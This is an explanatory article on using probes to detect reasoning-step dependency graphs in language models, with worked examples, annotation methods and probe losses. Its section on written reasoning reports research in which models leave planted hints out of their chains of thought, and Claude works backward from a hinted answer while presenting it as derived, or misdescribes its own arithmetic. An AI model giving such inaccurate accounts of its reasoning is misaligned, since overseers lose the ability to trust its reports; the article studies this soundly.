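# Probing language models for dependencies between reasoning steps in mathematics and multi-hop questions

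## What step dependencies are and how a probe looks for them

Mathematics word problems and many factual questions take several reasoning steps, and some steps directly use the result of an earlier one. This relation between two steps is called a step dependency. Researchers want to know whether the numbers a language model computes while it processes a problem contain information about these dependencies. To find out, they usually use a probe, a small predictor trained to recover a chosen property from those numbers.

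GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, contains a short example. In 3 years, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age. Ernesto is 11 years old. How old is Jayden now? The benchmark's worked answer adds 3 to 11 to get 14, halves 14 to get 7, and subtracts 3 to get 4. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, break the question and its answer into five statements:

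1. Ernesto is 11 years old now.
2. In 3 years, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age.
3. In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old.
4. In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old.
5. Jayden is 4 years old now.

An arrow runs from statement 1 to statement 3, because Ernesto's future age follows from his present age. Arrows also run from statements 2 and 3 to statement 4, because a solver needs both the rule about halves and the number to halve to find that Jayden will be 7. The last arrow runs from statement 4 to statement 5.

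The five statements and four arrows form a reasoning graph, in which the steps are the nodes and the dependencies are the arrows. No path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Statement 5 is the answer node, where all paths end. Researchers train and score a probe against a gold graph, which they take as correct, although two annotators may disagree about an arrow. For example, one could argue for another arrow from 2 to 3, because statement 2 is the only one of the two given facts that mentions the three years.

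A plain list loses much of this structure. In the list above, statement 2 comes directly before statement 3, but no arrow joins them, and a writer could swap statements 1 and 2 without changing the solution. The list also doesn't show that two lines of reasoning merge at statement 4. Longer problems branch too, and later steps use the same result several times. Zhong and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter, a collection of small deduction puzzles with explicit facts and rules. Fiona is cold, and cold people are green, so Fiona is green. Green people are young; people who are green and young are smart; smart people are red; and people who are green and red are nice. Three later conclusions depend directly on "Fiona is green", and the last of them, "Fiona is nice", is four steps away by the longest route. A written proof has to put the steps in some order, but several orders or wordings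 can express the same graph.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the vectors it receives. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In BERT-large, a 2018 Google model, each hidden state has 1,024 numbers. Qwen3-14B, the open Alibaba model that Zhong and colleagues study most closely, has 40 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces about 400 hidden states.

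Attention moves information between tokens. Within each layer, the model computes weights that set how much each token's new vector takes from the vectors of other tokens. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. When the model processes the question about Jayden and then the words "Jayden will be 7 years old", attention can carry information from the question into the hidden states on those words, perhaps including that 7 is an intermediate result and that one subtraction remains. A probe tests whether those hidden states contain this information.

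To build one, researchers freeze the model, so that its own parameters no longer change, and run many annotated problems through it. They save the hidden states for each statement, average them over the statement's tokens, and fit a predictor to the labels from the gold graph. The simplest predictor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products:

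score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state and w₁ to w_d are the weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, and the test uses problems not used in training. For reasoning graphs, Zhong and colleagues use three kinds of label: node depth (how far along the reasoning a step lies), pairwise distance (the number of arrows on the longest path between two steps) and adjacency (whether an arrow joins two steps directly). On the Jayden problem, a successful depth probe would give statement 5 the highest score and statement 1 the lowest.

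Researchers deliberately use a weak probe. A large neural network might learn to solve the problem itself from the hidden states, so its success would reveal little about the model under study. A weighted sum is much less able to do this, so if it succeeds on new problems, the hidden states probably contained the information in a fairly direct form.

A probe can instead take attention weights as its input. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 and LLaMA, two models that are now old, in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. An input of 100 tokens gives LLaMA millions of attention weights, so they pooled the weights and kept only those for the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. Their probe first separated useful statements from useless ones, then predicted the height of each useful statement in a reasoning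 tree. The trees had at most one intermediate node at each height, so the study did not show how well the method would work on graphs with branching and reuse.

### From syntax trees to reasoning graphs

The approach began with grammar, when Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the word vectors of ELMo and BERT contained a sentence's syntax tree, although neither model had been given trees during training. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "store" is next to "was" but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away (the example comes from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's plain-language account of the work). The structural probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences, so that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors, ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², comes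 close to the number of links between the two words. An algorithm then rebuilds the tree by connecting the words at the smallest total distance. This placed 81.7% of the links correctly with vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large, compared with 59.8% with vectors from an untrained network and 48.9% when each word was linked to its neighbour. BERT's training had therefore added a good deal that word order and an untrained network could not supply. Even for grammar, squared distances do not also capture the type and direction of a link, a gap that *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses. Hewitt and Manning suggested that their probe might help to find other kinds of graph.

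Two groups applied the idea to reasoning in 2026. Zhong and colleagues replaced Hewitt and Manning's words with statements and their syntax trees with reasoning graphs. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues looked for depth and distance first in an artificial task, where a model has to give the shortest path between two nodes of a small binary tree, and then in solutions to GSM8K problems. In the artificial task, the tree is part of the prompt, so researchers don't have to infer it from prose.

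### Three things people call a dependency

Some dependencies in the graph come from the problem, and others come from the method used to solve it. Jayden's age depends on both given facts, statements 1 and 2, whatever the method. Statements 3 and 4, which give Ernesto's and Jayden's future ages, belong to one particular method. Another method is to subtract half of 3 (1.5) from half of 11 (5.5), which also gives 4 without using either future age.

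A dependency can also belong to a written solution. GSM8K's worked answer halves 14 to get 7, so in that text "Jayden will be 7" depends on "Ernesto will be 14", and the published graph includes this dependency. Zhong and colleagues draw their GSM8K graphs from the benchmark's worked answers. Dawes and colleagues work from the steps of a reasoning trace and use a language model to judge how those steps relate to each other. The two sources of text could yield different but accurate graphs for the same problem.

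There are also causal dependencies in the model's computation, where one internal result feeds another and changing the first would change the second. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity representing Texas, followed by activity representing Austin as its capital. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes an earlier example, in which a small model performs a symbolic task with an internal procedure that climbs a tree one level per layer.

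A model's account of its reasoning can differ from its computation even in simple addition. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found parallel paths, one that approximates the total and another that determines its last digit. When asked about its method, Claude described the school procedure of carrying the 1. A reasoning graph based on that reply would correctly represent long addition but not the computation the researchers traced.

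The labels used to train a probe for step dependencies come from the problem or a written solution, because people can annotate those. Researchers often take the probe's success as evidence about the model's computation. Hou and colleagues concluded from their probing scores that the models in many cases go through multi-step reasoning internally, and the title *LLMs Think with DAGs* makes a claim about thinking based largely on probing. The inference may be right, but it also requires that the model uses the information the probe finds, and a hidden state can contain information that no later computation uses. In the main set-up of Zhong and colleagues, the model also receives the problem together with one statement supplied by the researchers, such as "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old". If a probe places this statement correctly in the graph, the model has represented where the statement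 fits, but the result doesn't show that the model would have gone through that step by itself.

Hewitt made a similar distinction in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), writing that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that particular probe can extract. To show that the model uses it, researchers need to intervene by changing the model's internal workings during a run, as in the swap of Texas for California. Hou, Dawes, Zhong and their colleagues all ran some kind of intervention alongside their probes, and the evidence for computational dependencies comes mainly from those experiments.

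### Why the written reasoning is not enough

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. This passage is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer, so researchers use probes to look for dependencies instead of just marking them in the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which information runs from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, in which it can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. A model might get 4 directly from the question about Jayden and write the 14 and the 7 without using them, and the text would look the same as if it had used them.

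Several experiments have planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it when it changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, depending on the model. Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

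However, hint experiments measure omissions, and a chain of thought that leaves out a hint might still describe the model's arithmetic correctly. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young summarises, came closer to testing step dependencies by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. The effect on the final answer varied substantially from task to task. So the answer depends on the written steps only some of the time, and the text alone gives no sure way to tell when.

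Anthropic's researchers observed that Claude, when given a hard mathematics problem with a hint about the answer, sometimes started from the suggested answer and found intermediate steps that would lead to it. The steps then depended on the answer, although the written solution presented the answer as following from the steps. The researchers detected this by tracing the model's computation, but their method captures only a fraction of that computation, and at the time a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A trained linear probe needs only one weighted sum per statement, so it is practical to examine thousands of solutions at every layer.

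## Annotating which step depends on which

To train a probe for step dependencies, researchers need gold dependency graphs for many problems, and more graphs to test it on. Some researchers generate the problems from graphs. Others start with existing problems and have people, a language model or a program analyser identify the dependencies. Generated problems have the most reliable dependency labels but the least natural text. With natural text, even careful annotators can draw different graphs for the same solution.

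Whatever the method, it needs a rule for when one step depends on another. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give an explicit one. They call the earlier steps that a step depends on its premises, and they set two conditions. The premises must be enough to check the step (verifiability), and removing any of them must make the check impossible (minimality). If P is the set of premises for step s, and F is 1 when a step can be checked and 0 when it can't, the conditions are:

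F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P

In the Jayden problem, statement 4 is "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old". Statements 2 and 3 meet both conditions for it, because half of 14 is 7 and neither statement is enough alone. Statements 1 and 2 also meet them, because a reader who knows that Ernesto is 11 and that Jayden will be half his age in 3 years can check the 7 with two calculations instead of one. The definition therefore allows two graphs unless annotators limit how much reasoning an arrow can cover. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) sets such a limit by requiring each step to follow from its premises through one basic operation, such as a substitution or a single use of a named lemma. This rules out statements 1 and 2 as the premises of statement 4.

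### Problems that come with a graph

Each ProofWriter proof lists the rules it applies, which directly give the dependencies between steps. iGSM, a synthetic arithmetic counterpart to GSM8K, has a generator that keeps the dependency graph behind every problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer et al., 2026) gives an example in which each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that number, or 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh, which is also 21. The problem is to find how many organs a salt marsh has.

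A solver first has to add a manatee's ilea and salivary glands to get its total organs, then multiply by the number of manatees. The total for one manatee isn't stated in the problem but follows from the categories. The generator records the arrows for this total too, so nobody has to decide whether an unstated quantity belongs in the graph.

The recorded graph can also be used to resolve cases that a human reader could not. Suppose a solution computes the organs in a manatee by adding 18 to the number of manatees in a marsh, when it should have used the number of salivary glands. The sum is right because both numbers happen to be 21, but the checking program rejects the step because it compares quantities as well as values. An annotator who saw only "21 + 18" in an ordinary worked answer would have to guess which 21 the writer meant.

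iGSM problems are artificial. The sentences follow templates, the quantities are strange, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. A probe that works on iGSM might fail on a problem written by a teacher.

Programming problems are closer to natural data, and most dependencies are still explicit in their solutions. A line of code that reads a variable depends on the line that last set it. Zhong and colleagues used this to build graphs for TACO, a collection of algorithmic coding problems with reference solutions in Python. Their converter parses a solution and draws arrows from the lines that produce a value to the lines that read it, and from each condition or loop header to the lines it controls. When a program calls a helper function, the converter inserts the function's steps into the graph at that point.

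When the converter finds no specific dependency for a line, it links the line to earlier statements anyway. Those arrows may reflect only the order in which the programmer wrote the code, and a dependency graph is supposed to show more than that. The method also discards a lot of material. Zhong and colleagues excluded solutions with features such as classes, exceptions or recursion, and kept easy and medium problems whose graphs had 5 to 100 nodes and a path of at least five arrows to the answer node. That left 170 problems for training, 30 for development and 60 for testing. With 60 test problems, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

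### Decompositions written by people

Several multi-hop question datasets already contain human-made structure that researchers can turn into graphs. MuSiQue composes questions of two to four hops from single-hop questions. The answer to one question fills a gap in the next, and each of these links becomes an arrow in the graph. In EntailmentBank, annotators arranged science facts into trees that lead to the answer to a school science question. A tree lets each statement support only one conclusion, so it can't represent the reuse in the ProofWriter example, where three later conclusions depend on "Fiona is green".

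StrategyQA, a 2021 collection of yes-or-no questions, has numbered sub-questions. For "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" they are:

1. When did Aristotle live?
2. When was the laptop invented?
3. Is #2 before #1?

The third sub-question refers to the first two by number, which gives two arrows, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. A short script can collect such references from the whole dataset. To probe a model the same way as on GSM8K, researchers would still have to turn the sub-questions into statements such as "Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC", "The first laptops appeared around 1980" and "Aristotle did not use a laptop".

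Two of these three statements are facts that the question doesn't contain, so someone has to choose them, and another person might choose differently. For example, one could reason that laptops need electricity and that ancient Greece had no supply of it. This argument is also correct, but it shares only the answer with the first, so the two graphs have no arrow in common. The first argument also assumes that nobody can use a device invented after their death. Most people would leave this out as too obvious, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

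GSM8K word problems give the annotator less choice, because the question contains most of the facts. Different ways of solving a problem can still give different graphs, so a human decomposition is best treated as a record of one good solution. Human annotation also takes far more labour than using a script or a language model, which is the main reason both probing papers used language models for GSM8K.

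### The rules for GPT-5 mini

GSM8K has a worked answer for each problem but no graph. Zhong and colleagues gave each question and its worked answer to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions for extracting the nodes and arrows.

Each node must be a complete sentence because the probe uses the hidden states on its words. For example, the answer node on the Jayden problem is "Jayden is 4 years old now" instead of just "4". Wherever possible, each node should contain exactly one fact or conclusion, and the graph should include only statements necessary for the solution.

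The prompt does not allow raw equations or calculator notation. In its example, "80/100*10 = 8" becomes "There are 8 more purple flowers than yellow flowers". This also helps with probing, because an equation such as 14/2 = 7 contains the earlier result it uses, so a probe could find the dependency just by matching the 14s.

Every node must come from the question or the worked answer. The prompt rules out nodes for common sense, outside knowledge and unit conversions unless the text states them. If the worked answer converts 2 hours to 120 minutes without explanation, there will be no node for "An hour has 60 minutes". GPT-5 mini may still use such knowledge to decide where an arrow goes. It may also add a step that the worked answer skips, but only if the step follows directly from what the text states.

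Each arrow goes from one or more premises to exactly one conclusion, and the list of premises must be complete. The graph can't contain a cycle, since a step that depended on itself would have no well-defined position. The prompt also includes instructions to keep the graph minimal but sufficient to get from the premises to the final answer, and to split combined facts where this makes the structure clearer.

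The ban on background facts is reasonable for GSM8K, where it stops the extraction model from filling the graph with trivia. On StrategyQA, it would exclude the facts the answer depends on. Given the Aristotle question and the answer "no", GPT-5 mini could not include the date of the laptop or the century in which Aristotle lived, so the graph would contain only the conclusion and no arrows. Researchers could make the facts part of the text by supplying them, along with the sub-questions, as the worked answer. But then the people who wrote those facts would have determined most of the graph before the language model was run.

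After the extraction, Zhong and colleagues kept only GSM8K graphs in which the longest path to the answer node had at least five arrows. The Jayden graph, whose longest path has only three, would not qualify. The filter makes the GSM8K graphs more comparable to those from ProofWriter, but it also selects longer solutions, in which the extraction model has more chances to make a mistake.

### The arrow from statement 2 to statement 3

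The prompt ends with the Jayden problem and its expected output, the graph with four arrows. That graph leaves out the debatable arrow from statement 2 to statement 3, "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old". Statement 2 is the only given fact that mentions the 3 years.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what an arrow means. The published graph is correct under the definition by Mukherjee and colleagues. Statement 3 contains the words "In 3 years", so anyone who knows that Ernesto is 11 can check it by adding 3. Statement 2 isn't needed for the check, so minimality rules it out. But if an arrow records where a solver gets the information to produce a step, statement 2 should also be a premise, because someone who knew only that Ernesto is 11 would have no way to know that his age in 3 years was relevant.

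The prompt can support either reading, since it asks for both all the premises and a minimal graph. One solution is to split statement 2 into the time of the comparison and the rule about halves, with an arrow from the time to statement 3. This would follow the instruction to split combined facts, but the published example leaves the statement whole. iGSM avoids the problem by giving numbers inside rules, such as the 3 in "3 more than", their own source node.

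Two annotators who agree on everything except this arrow would draw four and five arrows. If the five-arrow graph is the reference, the other annotator's precision is 4/4 and recall is 4/5:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

One reasonable disagreement on a small graph therefore lowers graph F1 by 11 points. The extra arrow also lengthens the longest path from statement 2 to the answer, so it affects the depth and distance labels as well as the label for that pair.

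This disagreement matters more because GPT-5 mini receives the same worked example with every GSM8K problem, so it may learn to omit an arrow whenever a number comes from inside a rule. Random mistakes in the gold graphs would mostly lower a probe's score. But if GPT-5 mini consistently omitted this kind of arrow, a probe could learn to omit it too and still score well, so the score wouldn't reveal the problem.

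### Annotating what the model wrote

The GPT-5 mini graphs describe GSM8K's reference solutions, so they miss anything a model does differently, such as repeating a step or making a mistake. Dawes and colleagues avoided this by annotating the model's own chain of thought. They collected 400 solutions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and 400 from an older Qwen chat model of the same size. Another language model judged which earlier steps were direct prerequisites of each step, and the researchers assembled these links into a graph. A correct solution that uses an unusual method therefore gets its own graph.

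This also means that every model has its own gold graphs. The chat model wrote shorter solutions than the reasoning model, and its graphs had fewer arrows, with a larger share of them joining consecutive steps. In a graph that is nearly a straight line, a step's depth is almost the same as its position in the text. A difference between two models' probe scores could therefore come from the shape of their graphs. Dawes and colleagues use this to explain why depth was slightly easier to recover from the chat model and distance slightly harder.

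Using the reference graph whenever the model's answer is correct would be convenient, but a correct answer may not come with a valid solution. Puduppully and colleagues tested how often it does, using iGSM problems and a 124-million-parameter model. They trained the model only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems. Their program checked that each written solution parsed, defined every name before using it, took the inputs required by the dependency graph, did the arithmetic correctly and ended at the right quantity.

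| Operations in the problem | Correct answers, out of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had an invalid solution. Of these solutions, 384 passed every check on syntax and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the dependencies in the problem. Nearly all of the 384 had a step that used the wrong inputs. A person who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them, and a reference graph would have given such steps arrows that the text doesn't support. The model is very small and the long problems lie outside its training range, so 31.6% isn't an estimate for a current model on GSM8K. The result still shows that filtering for correct answers can't replace checking the arrows.

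The same study also shows a limit on what a graph of the written text can reveal about the model's computation. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions that belonged to different problems. It still answered 81.7% of problems within the training range correctly, although it never wrote a valid solution. Most of its correct answers were on short problems, and a model trained to give only the answer did better, at 87.6%, so the swapped solutions probably didn't help. A judge might well find sensible links among the steps of such a solution, but those links would belong to a different problem from the one the model was answering.

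A milder version of the experiment scrambled the words in the opening sentences of the training solutions. At the lowest setting, which affected about a fifth of the tokens, the model answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, but again none of its solutions passed the checks. The model trained on clean solutions answered 58.0% correctly. In this case, text that no annotator could turn into a proper graph was about as useful to the model as clean text.

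### Step size and loose ends

Annotators also have to decide how large a step is. Zhang and colleagues expand (x + y)² in three steps, to (x + y)(x + y), then x² + xy + yx + y², then x² + 2xy + y². Most textbooks would do this in one line. Both versions are correct, but a path through this part of the solution has three arrows in the first version's graph and one in the second's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the division into steps isn't unique, and note that earlier work mostly defined steps by rules of thumb.

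Probes for depth and distance are sensitive to how finely annotators divide a solution into steps. If one annotator splits algebra finely and another doesn't, the same statement can be two or three levels deeper in one graph, even though they agree on what depends on what. A score based on rank order is less affected, since splitting one part of the solution more finely often leaves the order of the other statements unchanged.

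Models often write redundant steps. Zhang and colleagues call a graph logically closed if every node except the last has at least one outgoing arrow, so that nothing in the solution goes unused. In their example of a graph that fails this test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a competition problem about the area of a heptagon in 33 steps, eight of which went unused.

Two of the eight gave the order of points along the sides of a triangle. Later steps relied on this order to add up lengths, but the model hadn't listed it as a premise, so the graph left out dependencies that were present in the argument. Four more were side remarks, such as lengths the solution didn't need. The last two were areas from a method based on reflections, which the model abandoned just before the end. It then placed the figure on coordinates and calculated the area with a standard formula. All eight nodes look the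 same in the graph, and it took a careful reader to work out that only two of them needed more arrows.

Steps that don't lead to the answer cause a problem for the depth probe. Zhong and colleagues compute a node's depth from its longest path to the answer node, and these steps have no such path. Annotators can drop them, but then the graph leaves out part of the text's reasoning. Annotators can also keep the steps for the adjacency probe and leave their depth undefined.

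Either choice could affect a large part of the data. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash without its thinking mode answered correctly in 52.4% of attempts, but only 17.0% of attempts were both correct and logically closed. With thinking mode on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. In an earlier version of the paper, *DAG-Math* (2025), this model's graphs averaged 30.2 nodes and 45.1 arrows for all correct solutions, but 23.3 nodes and 30.8 arrows for those that were also logically closed. Part of this difference probably comes from the problems, because a model is more likely to write a logically closed solution to an easy one.

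Redundant steps can also depend on earlier ones, so an annotator who deletes them may delete real dependencies too. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of an iGSM problem but changed the question to ask about a different quantity. The model sometimes computed quantities that the new question didn't need, and between 89% and 97% of these were on the path to the quantity the problem had originally asked about.

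### Measured error rates

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well language models identify premises. They had Llama 3.1 8B write solutions to problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH benchmark and two other collections, and used OpenAI's o1-preview to label the premises of every step. Two of the authors then examined 71 samples and found a discrepancy in 4 of them (5.6%), usually because o1-preview had included an extra premise. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 14%. This check compared a language model's labels with human judgment and didn't measure how often two people would agree with each other.

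The researchers used o1-preview's labels as the reference to test other models, which had to list all the premises of a step at once. The judge worked in a similar way for Dawes and colleagues. The table gives average precision (the share of a model's arrows that were in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference arrows that the model found) for four of the models.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
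|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% | 51% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 98% | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 95% | 73% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 94% | 69% | 90% |

The models found most of the arrows but added many that the reference didn't contain. On MATH, about three in ten of GPT-4o's arrows were extra. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall because they use premises to check solutions, and an extra premise does little harm there. But each extra arrow gives a probe a wrong label. All of these models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a single disputed arrow on the Jayden graph is enough to lower F1 to about 0.90, which is GPT-4o's score on GSM8K.

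When researchers asked GPT-4o about each pair of steps separately, its precision on correct GSM8K solutions fell from 89% to 75%, while its recall rose from 94% to 99%. The model often linked a step to a premise of its premise. On the Jayden problem, this would add an arrow from "Ernesto is 11 years old now" to "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old". The longest paths and the labels for depth and distance would stay the same, but the adjacency label for this pair would be wrong.

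Zhang and colleagues used o4-mini and a large Qwen model to build 2,894 graphs for competition problems of low to medium difficulty. They had the models specify the nodes first, then the premises of each node, and finally the justification for each link. They kept only graphs that were logically closed and reached the correct answer. In a human evaluation of 50 random graphs, 49 passed. This is the best result of its kind, but it applies only to graphs that had passed the filters, and 1 failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

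They also had different language models convert the same solutions into graphs, and found that overall measures such as the number of nodes and arrows were statistically equivalent across models. This supports using the graphs to study the size and shape of solutions. It is weaker evidence that the graphs are reliable enough for probing, because two graphs can have the same number of arrows in different places.

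Neither probing paper gives an error rate for its GSM8K graphs. Zhong and colleagues say they reviewed all AI-assisted annotations, but don't report how many graphs they corrected or how often two reviewers agreed. Dawes and colleagues don't name the judge model or report a human check of its graphs, and they describe this supervision as noisier than in their tree task. Results from Mukherjee's and Zhang's groups suggest that language models can produce usable graphs for problems like these, but both groups used different models and prompts, so their error rates don't necessarily apply here.

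### A procedure for new studies

A new study can measure the effect of annotation on its results at moderate cost. It should begin with written guidelines that settle at least these points, each with a worked example:

- whether an arrow means that a premise is needed to check a step or to produce it, and what happens to a number that appears inside a rule
- how many operations a single step may contain
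- which background facts become nodes
- whether to keep steps that never lead to the answer
- whether the graph describes a reference solution or the model's own text

Two people should then annotate the same random sample without seeing each other's work or the language model's output. The sample needs enough long solutions, because the filters tend to keep those. It helps if the annotators agree on the nodes before annotating the arrows. Otherwise one disagreement about step size will appear as several about arrows, making the agreement figure hard to interpret. The study can report agreement on the nodes separately.

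F1 is the natural measure of agreement on arrows because it can be compared directly with a probe's graph F1. It is twice the number of arrows two graphs share, divided by the sum of their arrow counts, which gives 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.89 for the two Jayden graphs. The percentage of step pairs on which annotators agree is misleading because most pairs have no arrow. A graph with 30 nodes has 435 pairs, so two annotators who each drew 45 arrows with none in common would still agree on 345 pairs, or 79%.

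Calculating the same agreement between each person and the language model shows whether the automatic graphs are about as good as a second annotator's. If people agree with each other at 0.89 and with the model at 0.87, the remaining errors are mostly a matter of judgement, but if they agree with the model at only 0.70, the prompt needs improving. Agreement between people also helps interpret the probe's score. If people agree at 0.89, a probe that scores 0.85 against one annotator's graphs matches them almost as well as a second person would.

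The researchers should train the probes separately on each annotator's graphs and test each version on both sets, using unseen problems. If the sample is too small for training, they can produce two full sets of automatic graphs under different guidelines. For GSM8K, this may only require adding the arrow from statement 2 to statement 3 in the prompt's example and rerunning the extraction. A finding such as "depth is easiest to recover in the middle layers" should hold for both sets of graphs. If the best layer or the ranking of two models changes, the finding depends on the annotation, and the study should report both results.

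## Building a probe for depth, distance and direct links

Each gold graph supplies labels for node depth, pairwise distance and adjacency (whether two nodes are directly linked), and a separate small probe learns to predict each. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) trained probes for depth and distance in *From Chains to DAGs*, the January version of *LLMs Think with DAGs*. The October revision added a probe for adjacency.

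### Labels for the Jayden problem

Depth starts from the answer node. Let r(v) be the number of arrows on the longest path from statement v to the answer node. The depth of v is then

depth(v) = (largest r in the graph) − r(v)

The subtraction reverses the scale so that the answer node has the greatest depth. In the Jayden graph, r is 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 for statements 1 to 5, so their depths are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Depth measures how close a statement is to the answer, so statement 2 has depth 1 even though it is a given fact that depends on nothing.

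The distance between two nodes is also the length of the longest path between them, and a pair that no path joins has no distance. The table gives the distance and adjacency labels for all ten pairs, first for the published graph and then for the same graph with the disputed arrow from statement 2 to statement 3 added.

| Statements | Distance | Direct arrow | Distance, disputed arrow added | Direct arrow, disputed arrow added |
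|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | none | no | none | no |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | no | 2 | no |
| 1 and 5 | 3 | no | 3 | no |
| 2 and 3 | none | no | 1 | yes |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | yes | 2 | yes |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | no | 3 | no |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | no | 2 | no |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |

In the published graph, eight of the ten pairs have a distance and four are adjacent. The extra arrow gives statement 2 a longer route to the answer, through statements 3 and 4, so its depth falls from 1 to 0. The arrow also changes three of the ten distance labels but only one adjacency label.

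With the extra arrow, statements 2 and 4 are directly linked but at distance 2. This can't happen in a syntax tree, where only one path joins any two words and a distance of 1 always means a direct link. In a reasoning graph, a statement can support a conclusion both directly and through other steps, so distance doesn't determine which pairs have an arrow.

A statement in a reasoning graph can also have several paths to the answer, so its distance from the answer can be measured along the longest or the shortest. In the ProofWriter example, "Fiona is green" is one arrow from the answer, "Fiona is nice", by the shortest path and four by the longest, because "Fiona is red" is also a premise of the final rule. Zhong and colleagues use the longest path to reflect all the reasoning a statement can contribute to.

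Using the longest path also keeps depth consistent with the direction of the arrows. "Fiona is young" follows from "Fiona is green" but is three arrows from the answer by any route. With shortest paths, it would count as an earlier step than the statement it depends on. Longest paths prevent this because, if an arrow runs from u to v, adding it to the longest path from v gives a longer path from u, so u always has the lower depth.

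### Running each statement through the model

For each statement, Zhong and colleagues give the frozen model the full problem, a line break and the text of that statement. The Jayden problem therefore takes five runs. In the run for statement 4, the input is the problem followed by "In 3 years, Jayden will be 7 years old". Statement 3 isn't included, so the number 14 doesn't appear in the input. The statement has to come after the problem because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens.

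Averaging the hidden states over the statement's tokens gives one vector, z, per statement per layer. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so a full sweep over the three kinds of label means training about 120 very small probes.

On ProofWriter, the January paper puts only the facts and rules before the statement. It leaves out the query, the claim to be judged true or false, even though the depth labels count back from that claim. When the model processes "Fiona is smart", nothing in the input marks "Fiona is nice" as the goal. The model's hidden states could still reflect how many rules it takes to derive "Fiona is smart". This number usually rises with depth, but the two can differ. The problem is smaller on GSM8K because its problems contain their question.

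A new study could include the query or count depth from the given facts instead. Counting from the facts would give the five Jayden statements depths of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with or without the disputed arrow.

### Three probes and their losses

All three probes are linear maps of rank one, which means that each reduces its input to a single number. The depth probe gives each statement a score, D(v) = w·z_v, the weighted sum introduced earlier. Training compares statements from the same graph whose depths differ by exactly one. If u is the deeper of the two, the loss is

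log(1 + e^−(D(u) − D(v)))

The loss is 0.13 if u scores 2 points higher than v, 0.69 if they score the same and 2.13 if u scores 2 points lower. The Jayden graph gives five comparisons: statements 2 and 3 should each score higher than statement 1, statement 4 higher than statements 2 and 3, and statement 5 higher than statement 4. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of −7, −6, −6, −5 and −4 give the same loss as 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The scores put the statements in order, but a difference of 1 need not mean one reasoning step.

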